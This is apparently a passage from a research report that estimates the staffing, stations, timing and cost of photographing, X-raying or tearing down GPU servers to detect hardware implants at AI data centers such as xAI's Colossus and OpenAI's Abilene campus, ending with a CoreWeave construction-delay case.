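Racks already spend days in testing, and some of the inspection can happen during that time. The company that assembles a rack normally checks the cooling loop for leaks, switches on each tray and confirms that every part responds with the expected serial number and firmware version. It then runs diagnostic programs on the GPUs and their memory and measures the speed of the links between them. During burn-in, it keeps the whole rack under heavy load, often for one to three days, so that weak parts fail before the customer receives them. After delivery, the data center runs a shorter version of these tests, called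 acceptance tests, and adds tests across many racks. Nvidia sells software called Mission Control that configures and validates its newer racks and checks their health afterwards.

A well-designed implant would probably pass these tests, as it would a factory's electrical tests, but they can still help an inspector. An implant on a high-speed link may cause errors, so a tray with an unusual error rate is a good candidate for X-ray. Testers could also record the power use of all 18 compute trays under the same load and look for one that differs, although normal variation between chips would hide a small implant.

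Firmware can be checked during the same period. According to Nvidia, owners of a Vera Rubin rack can obtain cryptographic proof that the firmware and drivers on its CPUs, GPUs and network cards match Nvidia's reference values. The proof is reliable only if those values are correct and the startup checks behind it work, and Lyakhov and Michael bypassed one such check. Vera Rubin also encrypts the links between its chips, a protection that Harrison and colleagues recommend.

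The photographs, X-rays and any teardown should come before burn-in, because technicians have to retest any tray they open afterwards. The hour of testing for each rebuilt tray could then become part of the burn-in of the whole rack, which would save about 22 station-hours per rack. But if a rebuilt tray turns out to be faulty, technicians have to find it among 27 and repeat part of the burn-in.

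Reviewers can check the images during the tests without any such risk. In the middle case with closed-tray X-rays, they need about 9 labor-hours for a rack's radiographs and another 4.5 for its photographs, so two people could finish within the first day of burn-in. If they found something suspicious, the buyer could stop the test and pull the tray.

Vera Rubin racks may allow more overlap between inspection and burn-in. Nvidia says that technicians can replace trays while the rest of the rack keeps working, and that the rack can run with some trays missing. If this holds in practice, inspectors could X-ray the trays one at a time during burn-in, and each tray would miss less than an hour of the load test, plus any restart time. Only the tests that need all 72 GPUs at once would have to wait. An owner could also inspect trays this way after the cluster had started work, with 4 of a rack's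 72 GPUs idle at a time, but any implant would be running until the inspectors reached its tray.

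## Fitting inspection into the 122-day build of xAI's Colossus

To photograph and X-ray every GPU server in the first Colossus cluster, xAI would have needed about 13 inspection stations if the work had been spread over the whole 122-day build, or about 83 if it had to fit into 19 days. Colossus is an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in September 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The calculation is hypothetical, as no public record suggests that xAI inspected the servers for tampering or that anyone tampered with them. Colossus is a hard test for inspection because it was built unusually fast.

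### What the 122, 19 and 92 days cover

Musk wrote that his team built the cluster in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). SpaceX, which had bought xAI, gave the same figure in its 2026 *S-1/A*, a share-offering document, and added that xAI reused the shell of an existing factory. According to the filing, a new 100-megawatt data center on an empty site usually takes about two years to build.

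Counting back 122 days from 2 September gives a start date of 3 May. *Colossus 1*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers, dates the first construction work to 24 April, when a new road appeared on the site. The nine-day difference hardly matters here. It is harder to say whether all 100,000 GPUs were working on 2 September, because Epoch AI's timeline relies partly on xAI's own disclosures and so is not an independent check.

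NVIDIA (2024) reports that 19 days passed between the first rack reaching the floor and the start of training. Training can begin on part of a cluster, so some racks may have arrived after those 19 days. Colossus reportedly began running in July 2024. If so, the first rack came no later than 12 July, and deliveries could have continued for another 52 days before Musk's announcement.

| Date | Event | GPUs online |
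|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Construction starts, according to Epoch AI | 0 |
| 3 May 2024 | Start implied by Musk's 122 days | 0 |
| 12 July 2024 | Latest date for the first rack, if training began in July | 0 |
| 11 August 2024 | Epoch AI's first estimate of working GPUs | 25,000 |
| 2 September 2024 | End of Musk's 122 days | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | Epoch AI's date for the doubled cluster | 200,000 |

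xAI's claim that it then doubled the cluster in 92 days is the least clear. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* also gives 276 days from breaking ground to the full 200,000 GPUs, which leaves 154 days after the first 122. The 92 days therefore cannot cover the whole period between the two milestones. If they ended on 17 February, they began on 17 November, but NVIDIA had reported on 28 October that the doubling was already under way. xAI probably started or stopped the count at a point it has not defined.

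### What inspectors would have had to open

*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024) is the best public description of the hardware. Supermicro sponsored the tour, and Kennedy left some details vague because he considered the project sensitive. Each GPU rack holds eight liquid-cooled servers with eight H100s apiece, so 100,000 GPUs require 12,500 servers in about 1,560 racks. The racks stand in groups of eight, and the first cluster fills four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each. Epoch AI's estimate for 11 August therefore matches one finished hall.

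The design would help inspectors. A technician can detach a server's coolant hoses with one hand and pull out its trays while the server stays in the rack. Cold plates are also easier to X-ray through than the tall heat sinks of an air-cooled server. But a full teardown would need a leak test of about half an hour, which the previous section's estimate for an 8-GPU server doesn't include.

Besides the 12,500 servers, Kennedy saw storage servers, racks of ordinary CPU servers and many network switches in the building. An attacker might prefer to tamper with one of these because fewer people would think to open it. Each GPU also has its own network card from the BlueField-3 family, whose startup check Lyakhov and Michael bypassed.

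### Stations, staff and floor space

The table uses the middle estimates for an 8-GPU server, which are 1 station-hour and 2 labor hours for photographs, 2 station-hours and 3.5 labor hours for photographs and closed-tray X-rays, and 9 station-hours and 9 labor hours for a full teardown. It assumes that each station runs for 16 productive hours a day and that each person does 40 hours of inspection work a week, which is optimistic. The floor space is a guess of 30 m² per station, including aisles and room for trolleys. The first figure in each cell spreads the work over 122 days and the second over 19.

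| Depth and share of servers | Station-hours | Stations (122 / 19 days) | Staff (122 / 19 days) | Floor space in m² (122 / 19 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 5% | 625 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 12 | 30 / 90 |
| Photographs, 20% | 2,500 | 2 / 9 | 8 / 47 | 60 / 270 |
| Photographs, 100% | 12,500 | 7 / 42 | 36 / 230 | 210 / 1,260 |
| Photographs and X-rays, 5% | 1,250 | 1 / 5 | 4 / 21 | 30 / 150 |
| Photographs and X-rays, 20% | 5,000 | 3 / 17 | 13 / 81 | 90 / 510 |
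| Photographs and X-rays, 100% | 25,000 | 13 / 83 | 63 / 400 | 390 / 2,490 |
| Full teardown, 5% | 5,625 | 3 / 19 | 9 / 52 | 90 / 570 |
| Full teardown, 20% | 22,500 | 12 / 75 | 33 / 210 | 360 / 2,250 |
| Full teardown, 100% | 112,500 | 58 / 371 | 160 / 1,040 | 1,740 / 11,130 |

The hours per server are the least certain input. Photographing and X-raying one server takes one station-hour in the low case and five in the high case, so inspecting all the servers in 19 days would take 42 stations in the low case and 206 in the high case, instead of 83.

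Staffing would have been a much bigger problem than floor space. Tearing down every server in 19 days would have required more than 1,000 technicians and image readers, all trained on the same server model before the first unit arrived. Even the largest line in the table would have taken up only 15% of the old factory's roughly 73,000 m².

Inspecting a random 5% of the servers would cost little, even if it had to be done in 19 days. If an attacker had altered 1% of the servers (125 machines), the sample would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If the attacker had altered only one server, the chance of including it would be just 5%.

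Sampling whole racks would disturb the build less than sampling single servers. If inspectors picked 20% of the servers at random, about 83% of racks (1 − 0.8⁸) would contain at least one of them and have to wait for inspection. If they picked 20% of the racks and inspected every server inside, the other 80% could be installed without waiting. The chance of catching one altered server is 20% either way. But sampling whole racks is more likely to miss an attacker who altered several servers in the same rack, because the inspectors would see either all of them or none.

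### How bunched the deliveries are

The table's 122-day figures are lower limits that xAI could not have reached on site, because servers arrived only once part of the building was ready for them. Inspectors would have had nothing to do for about the first two months. If deliveries ran evenly over the 52 days from 12 July, photographing and X-raying every server would take 31 stations.

Even 31 stations would probably be too few. By Epoch AI's dates, 25,000 GPUs were online on 11 August and another 75,000 came online in the next 22 days. If the servers arrived at the same pace as they came online, about 426 would arrive each day during those 22 days, but the stations could release only 248. The queue would reach roughly 3,900 servers by 2 September and take 16 days to clear, even though the stations would have been half idle until 11 August. Keeping up during those 22 days would take 54 stations.

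The servers may have waited between delivery and coming online. Kennedy visited during construction and saw crews moving huge power cables into place, and a rack cannot run without power and cooling water. If some servers stood in the halls for a week or two waiting for either, inspectors could have used that time without delaying the build. Only xAI's delivery records would show how long the servers waited.

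Inspectors could also continue after training started, and little computing would be lost if technicians took servers out a few at a time. An owner would still be reluctant to interrupt training jobs, and Kennedy could not open a server on his later visit because all of them were running such jobs. With 13 stations, technicians would inspect about 100 servers a day. If each server were out of use for half a day, about 50 of the 12,500 would be out at any moment, or 0.4%. Over the four months needed to inspect every server, the loss would equal half a day of the whole cluster's output. The main objection is that an implant could operate for up to four months before its server was inspected.

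### A line one-fifth too small

Suppose that all 12,500 servers arrive evenly over 19 days, 658 a day, and that the buyer wants photographs and X-rays of each. The line needs about 42 photography benches and 42 X-ray machines. The buyer has only 33 of each, about a fifth too few. Every server spends an hour at a bench and an hour at a machine, so the line releases:

33 machines × 16 hours = 528 servers a day

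The queue grows by 130 servers a day. A server that arrives on day 10 waits two and a half days for its turn. By the end of day 19 about 2,470 servers are waiting, which is 20,000 GPUs or a fifth of the cluster. The line needs another 4.7 days to clear them. In general:

delay = delivery days × (arrivals per day ÷ releases per day − 1)

An inspection line with four-fifths of the required capacity finishes late by a quarter of the delivery period, which is almost five days on a 19-day schedule. Over a 122-day delivery, the same shortfall would cause a delay of about 30 days, but the planners would have months to notice the shortfall and buy more machines.

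The buyer has cheaper remedies than more X-ray machines. Running the line 20 hours a day instead of 16 raises its output to 660 servers a day, which is just enough if the buyer can staff the extra hours and nothing breaks down. X-raying four servers in five also clears the queue, if the buyer adds nine benches so that every server can be photographed. Or the buyer could start training in the first three halls while the fourth waits, as xAI seems to have started training before all its racks were running. The cost of finishing the last fifth of the servers late depends on what their idle GPUs could have earned.

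### Inspecting at the assembler's plant

Inspectors at an assembler's plant would have more time than inspectors in Memphis, because an assembler needs weeks to build 1,560 racks. Supermicro's chief executive said in August 2024 that the company could ship about 1,000 liquid-cooled racks a month in the previous quarter and could now ship 1,500, according to The Next Platform's *Supermicro Financials Get Better As The Company Gets Bigger*. At those rates, the racks for Colossus would take up the company's entire liquid-cooled output for 32 to 48 days.

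If the inspectors kept pace with production, photographing and X-raying every server would take 49 stations and about 240 people over 32 days, or 33 stations and about 160 people over 48 days. Either option would need less than 60% of the stations required for a 19-day line on site, and the work could start before the building in Memphis was ready.

The published capacity figures are rough. Constellation Research's *Supermicro sees fiscal 2025 revenue of $26 billion to $30 billion* gives a capacity, at about the same time, of 5,000 racks a month, more than 2,000 of them liquid-cooled. Actual deliveries of liquid-cooled racks were much lower. In October 2024 Supermicro (2024) announced that it had delivered more than 2,000 since June, or around 110 a week. If Supermicro supplied every GPU rack in Colossus, the project accounted for over three-quarters of those deliveries. But Dell was also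 a partner in the project, and any Dell servers would need their own reference images and probably a second team.

Parts shortages could also give the inspectors extra time. The Next Platform reports that shortages of liquid-cooling equipment pushed about $800 million of Supermicro's sales out of one quarter. Inspectors could X-ray any servers that were waiting only for their cold plates.

Because an attacker could still reach the servers in transit, technicians would have to seal each one and guards would have to travel with the trucks. Checking the seals on arrival, at five minutes per server, would take about 1,040 labor-hours, or ten people for 19 days. To see whether the seals had worked, the buyer could also photograph a random 5% of the servers on site with three stations and 12 people.

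Some equipment is finished only on site. Kennedy describes technicians cutting each optical fiber to length and labeling it. Each GPU server has nine network links, so the servers alone have 112,500 places where someone could plug a small device in between a cable and its socket. Looking at each for ten seconds would take about 310 labor-hours, which three people could complete in 19 days, but they could do it only after the cabling crews have finished.

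### Finding enough image readers

Few people can tell a harmless difference from an implant in an X-ray of a GPU server, so a buyer would find it harder to add inspectors than benches. There seems to be no published count of people with this skill. Those with the closest experience are probably engineers who investigate failed electronics, X-ray operators at board factories, and government specialists, all of whom have other jobs.

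If judging flagged differences takes 1.5 of the 3.5 labor-hours per server, which is a guess, 12,500 servers require 18,750 hours of image reading. Finishing in 19 days would take about 170 readers working 40 hours a week. The NSA technician's account of 1984 suggests that few people can read images that look alike attentively for that long. At 20 hours a week, the buyer would need about 350 readers. Around 25 people did all the inspection work in the search of the embassy equipment.

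Spreading the reading over the 48 days of production at the assembler's plant lowers the number of readers needed to about 140, each reading for 20 hours a week. That number would fall further if software cleared more of the harmless differences, and would double if two people read every image.

Technicians in Memphis could take the images and send them over a protected link to readers elsewhere, who could cover the night shift from another time zone. An intruder who obtained the images would learn exactly what the inspectors can and cannot see, so the link and the stored files would need almost as much protection as the servers.

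The buyer would also have to train the readers before the first rack arrived. It would make sense to train them on images of spare servers with dummy implants soldered on, and the buyer could keep mixing such images into the real work. If readers found 45 of 50 planted implants, their detection rate would be about 90%, with a plausible range from just under 80% to the high 90s. No published study of servers provides a miss rate, but these tests would produce one, at least for implants like the dummies.

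A team hired for 19 days would have little time to improve. xAI added 100,000 more GPUs within six months and then began a second site, so a permanent group of readers could have moved from one cluster to the next. That group would be busiest at an assembler, where servers for many buyers pass through every week.

### How many racks arrive each week

The later clusters in Memphis show roughly how fast an inspection line would have to work in 2025 and 2026. SpaceX reports that at the second site, Colossus II, it brought a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors online in 91 days and a second cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors online in 64 days. At 72 GPUs to a rack, each cluster has about 1,530 racks. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that a further 220,000 GB300s were in place by 15 June 2026, ten weeks after the date it gives for the second cluster.

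The station counts below cover photographs and closed-tray X-rays of every rack. They assume that stations run 16 hours a day, as above, and that inspecting a Colossus rack takes 16 station-hours and an NVL72 rack 22.

| Cluster | Racks | Days | Racks per week | Stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first 100,000 GPUs, whole build | 1,560 | 122 | 90 | 13 |
| Colossus, first 100,000 GPUs, if all came in 19 days | 1,560 | 19 | 576 | 83 |
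| Colossus, second 100,000 GPUs | 1,560 | 92 | 119 | 17 |
| Colossus II, first cluster | 1,530 | 91 | 118 | 24 |
| Colossus II, second cluster | 1,530 | 64 | 167 | 33 |
| Colossus II, expansion to June 2026 | 3,060 | 70 | 306 | about 60 |

Epoch AI's dates suggest that SpaceX's counts of 91 and 64 days leave out part of the work. Land clearing at Colossus II began on 28 February 2025, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster to around 19 October, almost eight months later, and the second to about 6 April 2026, 169 days after the first. SpaceX does not define its counts, but they may run from the arrival of the first equipment. If so, the weekly rates in the table are closer to true delivery rates than the 90 a week for the first Colossus cluster, which is an average that includes the months when the building was not ready.

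Even in its busiest period, Colossus II's weekly rate was little more than half that of a 19-day Colossus delivery. A line of 83 stations would therefore be larger than any of these later clusters needed, and the buyer could have spread the line's cost over several of them.

An assembler that serves many buyers would need even more stations and people. Supermicro planned to reach 3,000 liquid-cooled racks a month by the end of 2024, or about 690 a week. If all of them were GPU racks like those in Colossus, photographing and X-raying every server would keep about 99 stations and 485 people busy all year. A random 5% sample would need 5 stations and about 25 people, roughly the size of the NSA's team in 1984.

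## The Abilene campus: inspection cost beside hardware cost

Photographing and X-raying every GPU tray on OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, would cost about $27 million, or 0.14% of the price of the computing hardware. Taking every tray apart would cost about $160 million, or 0.85%, with more than half of that due to damaged trays and used-up parts. The campus will have four times as many GPUs as the first Colossus cluster, and Oracle has disclosed enough about deliveries for us to count the racks. The wages, machine prices and damage rates below are assumptions, so the totals could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

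### How large the campus is

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a data center program that OpenAI runs with Oracle and other partners. The developer Crusoe is constructing eight buildings there. OpenAI told Bloomberg that Oracle was in charge of buying and operating the computers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. Oracle would therefore have to arrange any inspection, although OpenAI, which trained its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the site, may have more to lose from an implant.

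Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that the campus will draw about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) in total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that 824 megawatts (MW) of this will reach the computing equipment, or 103 MW per building. Most of the rest will go to cooling.

Three sources point to a capacity of roughly 400,000 GPUs at Abilene. R&D World gives that number as the site's maximum. Epoch AI estimates 50,000 GPUs in Building 1, or 400,000 across eight similar buildings. Oracle's delivery reports provide a better check. In June 2026, Oracle's *From the Q4 Earnings Call* put deliveries at 42% of Abilene's capacity. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* put the share at 75% by 10 September and reported that Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs there during the quarter. If those GPUs account for the 33-point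 increase, the whole campus would hold about 397,000.

At 72 GPUs to a rack, 400,000 GPUs fill about 5,560 NVL72 racks, which hold 100,000 compute trays and 50,000 NVLink switch trays. Epoch AI thinks the campus uses both B200 and B300 chips, so some racks are probably the GB300 version.

| Buildings | Epoch AI's date for full operation | GPUs on site, at 50,000 per building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | 50,000 |
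| 2 | 24 December 2025 | 100,000 |
| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | 200,000 |
| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | 300,000 |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 (projection) | 400,000 |

Epoch AI estimates many of these dates from satellite images, and they can be weeks too early. For example, Oracle's 42% in June amounts to less than three and a half buildings, but Epoch AI already counted four. In April 2026, Epoch AI pushed back its dates for most of the unfinished buildings after Oracle said that only 200 MW was running, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The September entry is more reliable because an Oracle executive told investors that the customer had received six of the eight buildings. Oracle gave no date for the last two.

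Crusoe is building two more halls on the same land for Microsoft, which took over an expansion that OpenAI had declined, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). The figures here exclude these two halls.

Oracle's 131,000 GPUs in one quarter amount to about 1,820 racks, or 140 a week. An inspection line at Abilene would have needed to release racks at that rate in the summer of 2026 to keep its queue from growing.

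### What a rack and a gigawatt cost

According to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), analysts at the brokerage Bernstein estimate that data center capacity costs $5.9 million per GB200 rack, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the building, power and cooling. They put the total at about $35 billion per gigawatt.

Nvidia gives a much higher figure, $50–60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein thinks Nvidia is looking ahead to later, more expensive generations, though Nvidia also has an interest in persuading investors that each gigawatt brings in a lot of money. Barclays uses the same range and assigns 65% to 70% of it to computing and networking, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's 'Jensen Math' Of $50 Billion Revenue Per GW* (2025). For the newer Vera Rubin racks, the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers,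 expects up to $47 billion per gigawatt, with 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* compares that rack price with a Morgan Stanley estimate of around $8 million.

| Who made the estimate | Hardware | Cost per GW | Cost per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | GB200 | $35 billion | $3.4 million, or $5.9 million with the building |
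| Epoch AI | Abilene | $38 billion (calculated) | $5.6 million with the building (calculated) |
| Nvidia | not given | $50–60 billion | not given |
| Barclays | not given | $50–60 billion | not given |
| Foxconn's chairman | Vera Rubin | up to $47 billion | $9.1 million |
| Morgan Stanley | Vera Rubin | not given | about $8 million |

Some of the spread arises because sources count gigawatts differently. Epoch AI puts the cost of the finished Abilene campus at $31.2 billion. That is $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, as in the table, but $26 billion per gigawatt of the campus's 1.2 GW total. Cost per rack doesn't depend on how gigawatts are counted, and Epoch AI's and Bernstein's figures for it are within about 5% of each other.

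The calculations below use Bernstein's $3.4 million per rack, which gives $18.9 billion of hardware at Abilene. The per-rack figure appears to include networking and storage. Bernstein's shares for GPUs (39%), CPUs (3%), networking (13%) and storage (1% to 1.5%) add up to about 57% of the total cost, and $3.4 million is 58% of the $5.9 million total per rack. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) brief, cites a McKinsey estimate of about 65% for servers, storage and networking. Using that share would make the hardware bill slightly higher and inspection cost slightly lower as a share of it.

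### The cost formula and its inputs

The program has four costs:

annual cost = machines and rooms, spread over their life + labor-hours × cost per labor-hour + broken and reworked units + secure storage

Oracle's deliveries to Abilene run for about 17 months. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that all the racks arrive within one year, so the annual cost equals the cost of inspecting the campus once. The inspection line has enough stations for 140 racks a week, and some stand idle in quieter months. The hours per rack are the middle estimates for an NVL72.

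**Machines and rooms.** A buyer can turn a purchase price into a yearly cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, which covers both wear and the return that the money could have earned elsewhere:

factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the life in years. A machine that lasts five years has a factor of 0.24 at a 6.4% cost of capital. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings in its cost model of a one-gigawatt data center, and this calculation applies them to inspection machines and rooms, respectively. The planning guesses from earlier sections are $1 million for a 450 kV X-ray cabinet and $500,000 for a factory X-ray machine. Two further guesses are $100,000 for a photography or teardown bench and $10,000 per square meter for a secure room, or $300,000 per station.

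**Labor.** The assumed average wage is $40 an hour, with technicians earning $30 and doing 60% of the work, and image readers earning $55 and doing the rest. Staff with a government security clearance might cost 25% more. Benefits and payroll taxes add 40% to wages. Staff spend perhaps 70% of their paid time on inspection and the rest on leave, in training or waiting for trays.

$40 × 1.25 × 1.4 ÷ 0.7 = $100 per labor-hour

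None of these four inputs comes from a survey. A buyer can replace the wages with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' local figures for quality inspectors and electronics technicians. The clearance premium is harder to estimate, because a private company generally cannot get its staff cleared unless it has a government contract that requires access to classified information. Without such a contract, it would have to hire people who already hold clearances or pay for its own background checks.

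**Broken and reworked units.** A compute tray costs around $150,000, based on Bernstein's shares for GPUs and CPUs plus an allowance for boards and network cards. If a full teardown damages 1% of compute trays, the rate used earlier, and the average repair costs half the price of a tray, the loss averages $750 per tray taken apart. This ignores damage to the cheaper NVLink switch trays, which might add a tenth to the losses. Pulling out a tray and lifting its cover is much safer, with an assumed damage rate of one in 2,000. A teardown also uses about $100 of seals and thermal material per compute tray and $50 per switch tray.

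If each rack spends three days in inspection, about 60 racks at a time need roughly 300 m² of secure storage. Two guards on duty around the clock, at $60 an hour each, cost $1.05 million a year, which is most of the storage bill.

### Totals for the three depths

The table gives the cost in millions of dollars if Oracle inspected every tray on the campus.

| Cost | Photographs only | Photographs and closed-tray X-rays | Full teardown |
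|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and rooms | 0.9 | 4.8 | 11.3 |
| Labor | 10.0 | 17.2 | 60.0 |
| Broken and reworked units | 3.8 | 3.8 | 87.5 |
| Storage and guards | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| **Total for GPU racks** | **16.1** | **27.2** | **160.2** |
| Network switches (separate) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 9.5 |

With X-rays of closed trays, the inspection program would cost about $4,900 per rack, compared with $3.4 million for the rack itself. It would employ around 155 people in the busiest weeks, while a full teardown would employ about 540.

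A smaller sample costs less in total but more per tray, because the guards and the first machine cost the same no matter how few trays are inspected. The next table leaves out the network switches, which add about 5%.

| Depth | Share of trays | Total cost | Cost per inspected tray | Share of hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 5% | $1.8 million | $240 | 0.01% |
| Photographs only | 20% | $4.1 million | $140 | 0.02% |
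| Photographs only | 100% | $16.1 million | $110 | 0.09% |
| Photographs and closed-tray X-rays | 5% | $2.5 million | $330 | 0.01% |
| Photographs and closed-tray X-rays | 20% | $6.4 million | $210 | 0.03% |
| Photographs and closed-tray X-rays | 100% | $27.2 million | $180 | 0.14% |
| Full teardown | 5% | $9.1 million | $1,210 | 0.05% |
| Full teardown | 20% | $32.9 million | $1,100 | 0.17% |
| Full teardown | 100% | $160 million | $1,070 | 0.85% |

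A buyer could also combine inspection depths. X-raying every closed tray and tearing down a random 5% would cost about $35 million, or 0.19% of the hardware cost. The X-rays would be aimed mainly at interdiction and the teardowns at seeding.

These totals exclude the income Oracle would lose if inspection delayed the cluster. That loss could be far larger than the cost of the inspection program.

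### Network switches

The switches that connect the racks to one another are separate from the NVLink trays inside each rack. An altered switch could intercept or disrupt traffic from many racks, so the switches deserve inspection at least as much as the servers do. Oracle first used its own Zettascale10 network design at Abilene. The number of switches there does not seem to be public.

Bernstein's breakdown puts switches at around 3% of total spending, or about $980 million for a campus of this size. If a large switch costs $70,000, which is a guess, Abilene has about 14,000 of them. A count of ports gives a similar answer. A network with three layers of switches and full bandwidth between them needs about five switch ports per GPU, and a large switch has 128 ports at 400 gigabits a second:

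5 × 400,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 15,600 switches

A switch is simpler than a compute tray, so the estimate assumes it takes half as long to inspect. Photographing and X-raying all 14,000 switches would cost $1.4 million, a small price for covering the equipment that carries nearly all the traffic between racks.

The optical modules at the ends of the network cables could cost more to inspect than the switches. Each contains its own chips, and swapping one takes seconds because it plugs into a socket from the outside. Three layers of links, with a module at each end, require up to six modules per GPU, or 2.4 million at Abilene. Copper cables and modules that carry two links would reduce that number. Inspecting each module for one minute would take 40,000 labor-hours, or $4 million. The totals above don't include this cost.

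### Which assumption matters most

The table shows inspection of every tray as a share of hardware cost when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | Range tested | Photographs and closed-tray X-rays | Full teardown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | none | 0.14% | 0.85% |
| Hours per tray | low and high estimates for an NVL72 | 0.07–0.32% | 0.66–1.37% |
| Cost per labor-hour | $60 to $200 | 0.11–0.24% | 0.72–1.17% |
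| Share of trays damaged | a third to three times the middle rate | 0.13–0.18% | 0.58–1.64% |
| Price of machines and rooms | half to double | 0.13–0.17% | 0.82–0.91% |

Inspection cost depends mostly on hours when trays stay closed and on the damage rate in a full teardown. The damage rate has the least evidence behind it, and a trial on 200 trays would be too small to measure it. If the true rate were 1%, the trial would break two trays on average but have a 13% chance of breaking none. The buyer would need to take apart a few thousand trays for a reliable estimate.

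Newly hired technicians work slowly and break more parts, so the high cases for hours and damage are likely to occur together. A full teardown would then cost about $410 million, or 2.2% of the hardware cost.

The price of the X-ray machines hardly matters as long as the buyer can keep using them. If Oracle discarded the equipment and rooms after Abilene, the cost of X-raying every closed tray would rise from $27 million to about $46 million, which is still only 0.24% of the hardware cost. Oracle has several other large campuses under way, so it could move the machines.

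Inspecting boards at the factory, before anyone fits the cooling plates, would avoid most of the damage. X-raying the two large boards in each of the 100,000 compute trays, at ten minutes per board, takes about 33,000 machine-hours, or six machines for a year. With one person loading and another reviewing images, this costs about $8 million, a twentieth of the teardown's cost. The buyer could then X-ray the closed trays on arrival to check for tampering in transit.

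The share would also fall with the next generation of hardware. At Foxconn's figure of $9.1 million per Vera Rubin rack, X-raying the closed trays would cost about 0.07% of the hardware price if the hours stayed the same. The cost of damage would not fall as a share of the hardware price, because a broken tray costs more to replace when trays are more expensive.

### When the program reaches 1% of hardware cost

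One percent of the hardware at Abilene is $189 million, or $1,260 for each of the 150,000 trays. To find the hours at which a program reaches that limit, subtract the costs that don't depend on time and divide the rest by the cost of spending one more labor-hour on every tray:

hours per tray = ($189 million − costs that do not depend on time) ÷ cost of one more hour on every tray

For closed trays, damage and storage would cost about $5 million. Each additional labor-hour per tray would add $15 million in labor and about $4 million in extra machines and rooms. The program would reach 1% of hardware cost at 9.6 labor-hours per tray, which is more than eight times the middle estimate of 1.15 hours and more than three times the high estimate of 3.

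A full teardown leaves less room for labor. Damage, supplies and storage cost $89 million, and each labor-hour per tray adds about $18 million, so the limit is 5.6 labor-hours per tray. The middle estimate of the labor needed is 4 hours and the high estimate is nearly 10. If technicians broke nothing, the limit would rise to 9.8 hours.

For a mixed program, a planner can use about ten labor-hours per tray as the 1% limit, minus 2.1 hours for every half-percent of compute trays that staff damage. At Abilene's hardware prices, no inspection that leaves the cooling plates in place comes close to that limit.

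## CoreWeave's late data center and the cost of a lost day

One lost day costs the owner of a 100,000-GPU cluster about $5–6 million, or $23 million at the rental prices of late November 2026. Photographing and X-raying every closed tray in such a cluster would cost about $7 million, a quarter of the estimate for Abilene. An inspection that delays the whole cluster by more than a day or so therefore costs more in lost time than in machines and labor. But some clusters are waiting for power or buildings anyway, and inspectors can work during that time.

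No company seems to have published what an inspection delay cost it. The closest public case is a construction delay at CoreWeave, which buys GPUs and rents them to AI laboratories, mostly on long contracts.

### A late building in Texas

On 10 November 2025 CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion (Fortune, 2025), a drop of $150 million at the midpoint. Chief executive Michael Intrator blamed a data center developer that was behind schedule. Analysts had expected $5.29 billion, and the shares fell more than 6% in extended trading (Reuters, *CoreWeave flags hit from data center delay, shares fall*, 2025).

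CoreWeave cut its forecast of capital expenditure by much more, from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. The company counts equipment as capital expenditure only once it is in service, and its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that most of the difference was infrastructure waiting for a building. The value of infrastructure not yet in service rose by $2.8 billion in one quarter, to $6.9 billion, according to the call transcript in Statementdog's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

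CoreWeave's results for the year were slightly better than its new forecast. Revenue was $5.13 billion, about $20 million below the bottom of the old range. Capital expenditure reached $14.9 billion, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, so some of the waiting equipment probably went into service sooner than managers had expected in November. The customer agreed to later start and end dates, so CoreWeave still expected to collect the full value of the contract.

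Intrator would not name the developer. Bisnow reports that several analysts believed it was Core Scientific, a former bitcoin-mining company that CoreWeave had just failed to buy. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted by iTiger as *CoreWeave’s Staggering Fall From Market Grace Highlights AI Bubble Fears*, names Core Scientific as the builder of a cluster in Denton, Texas, that CoreWeave planned to rent to OpenAI. The Journal's sources said rain and wind had kept contractors from pouring concrete there for about 60 days (Wang, 2025, *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B*). CoreWeave pushed back completion of the 260 MW site by several months.

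The weather was probably not the only cause. Core Scientific had already warned in February 2025 that a data center would slip from 2025 to early 2026, and iTiger's *US AI Data Center Narrative Shifts* suggests this was the one in Denton.

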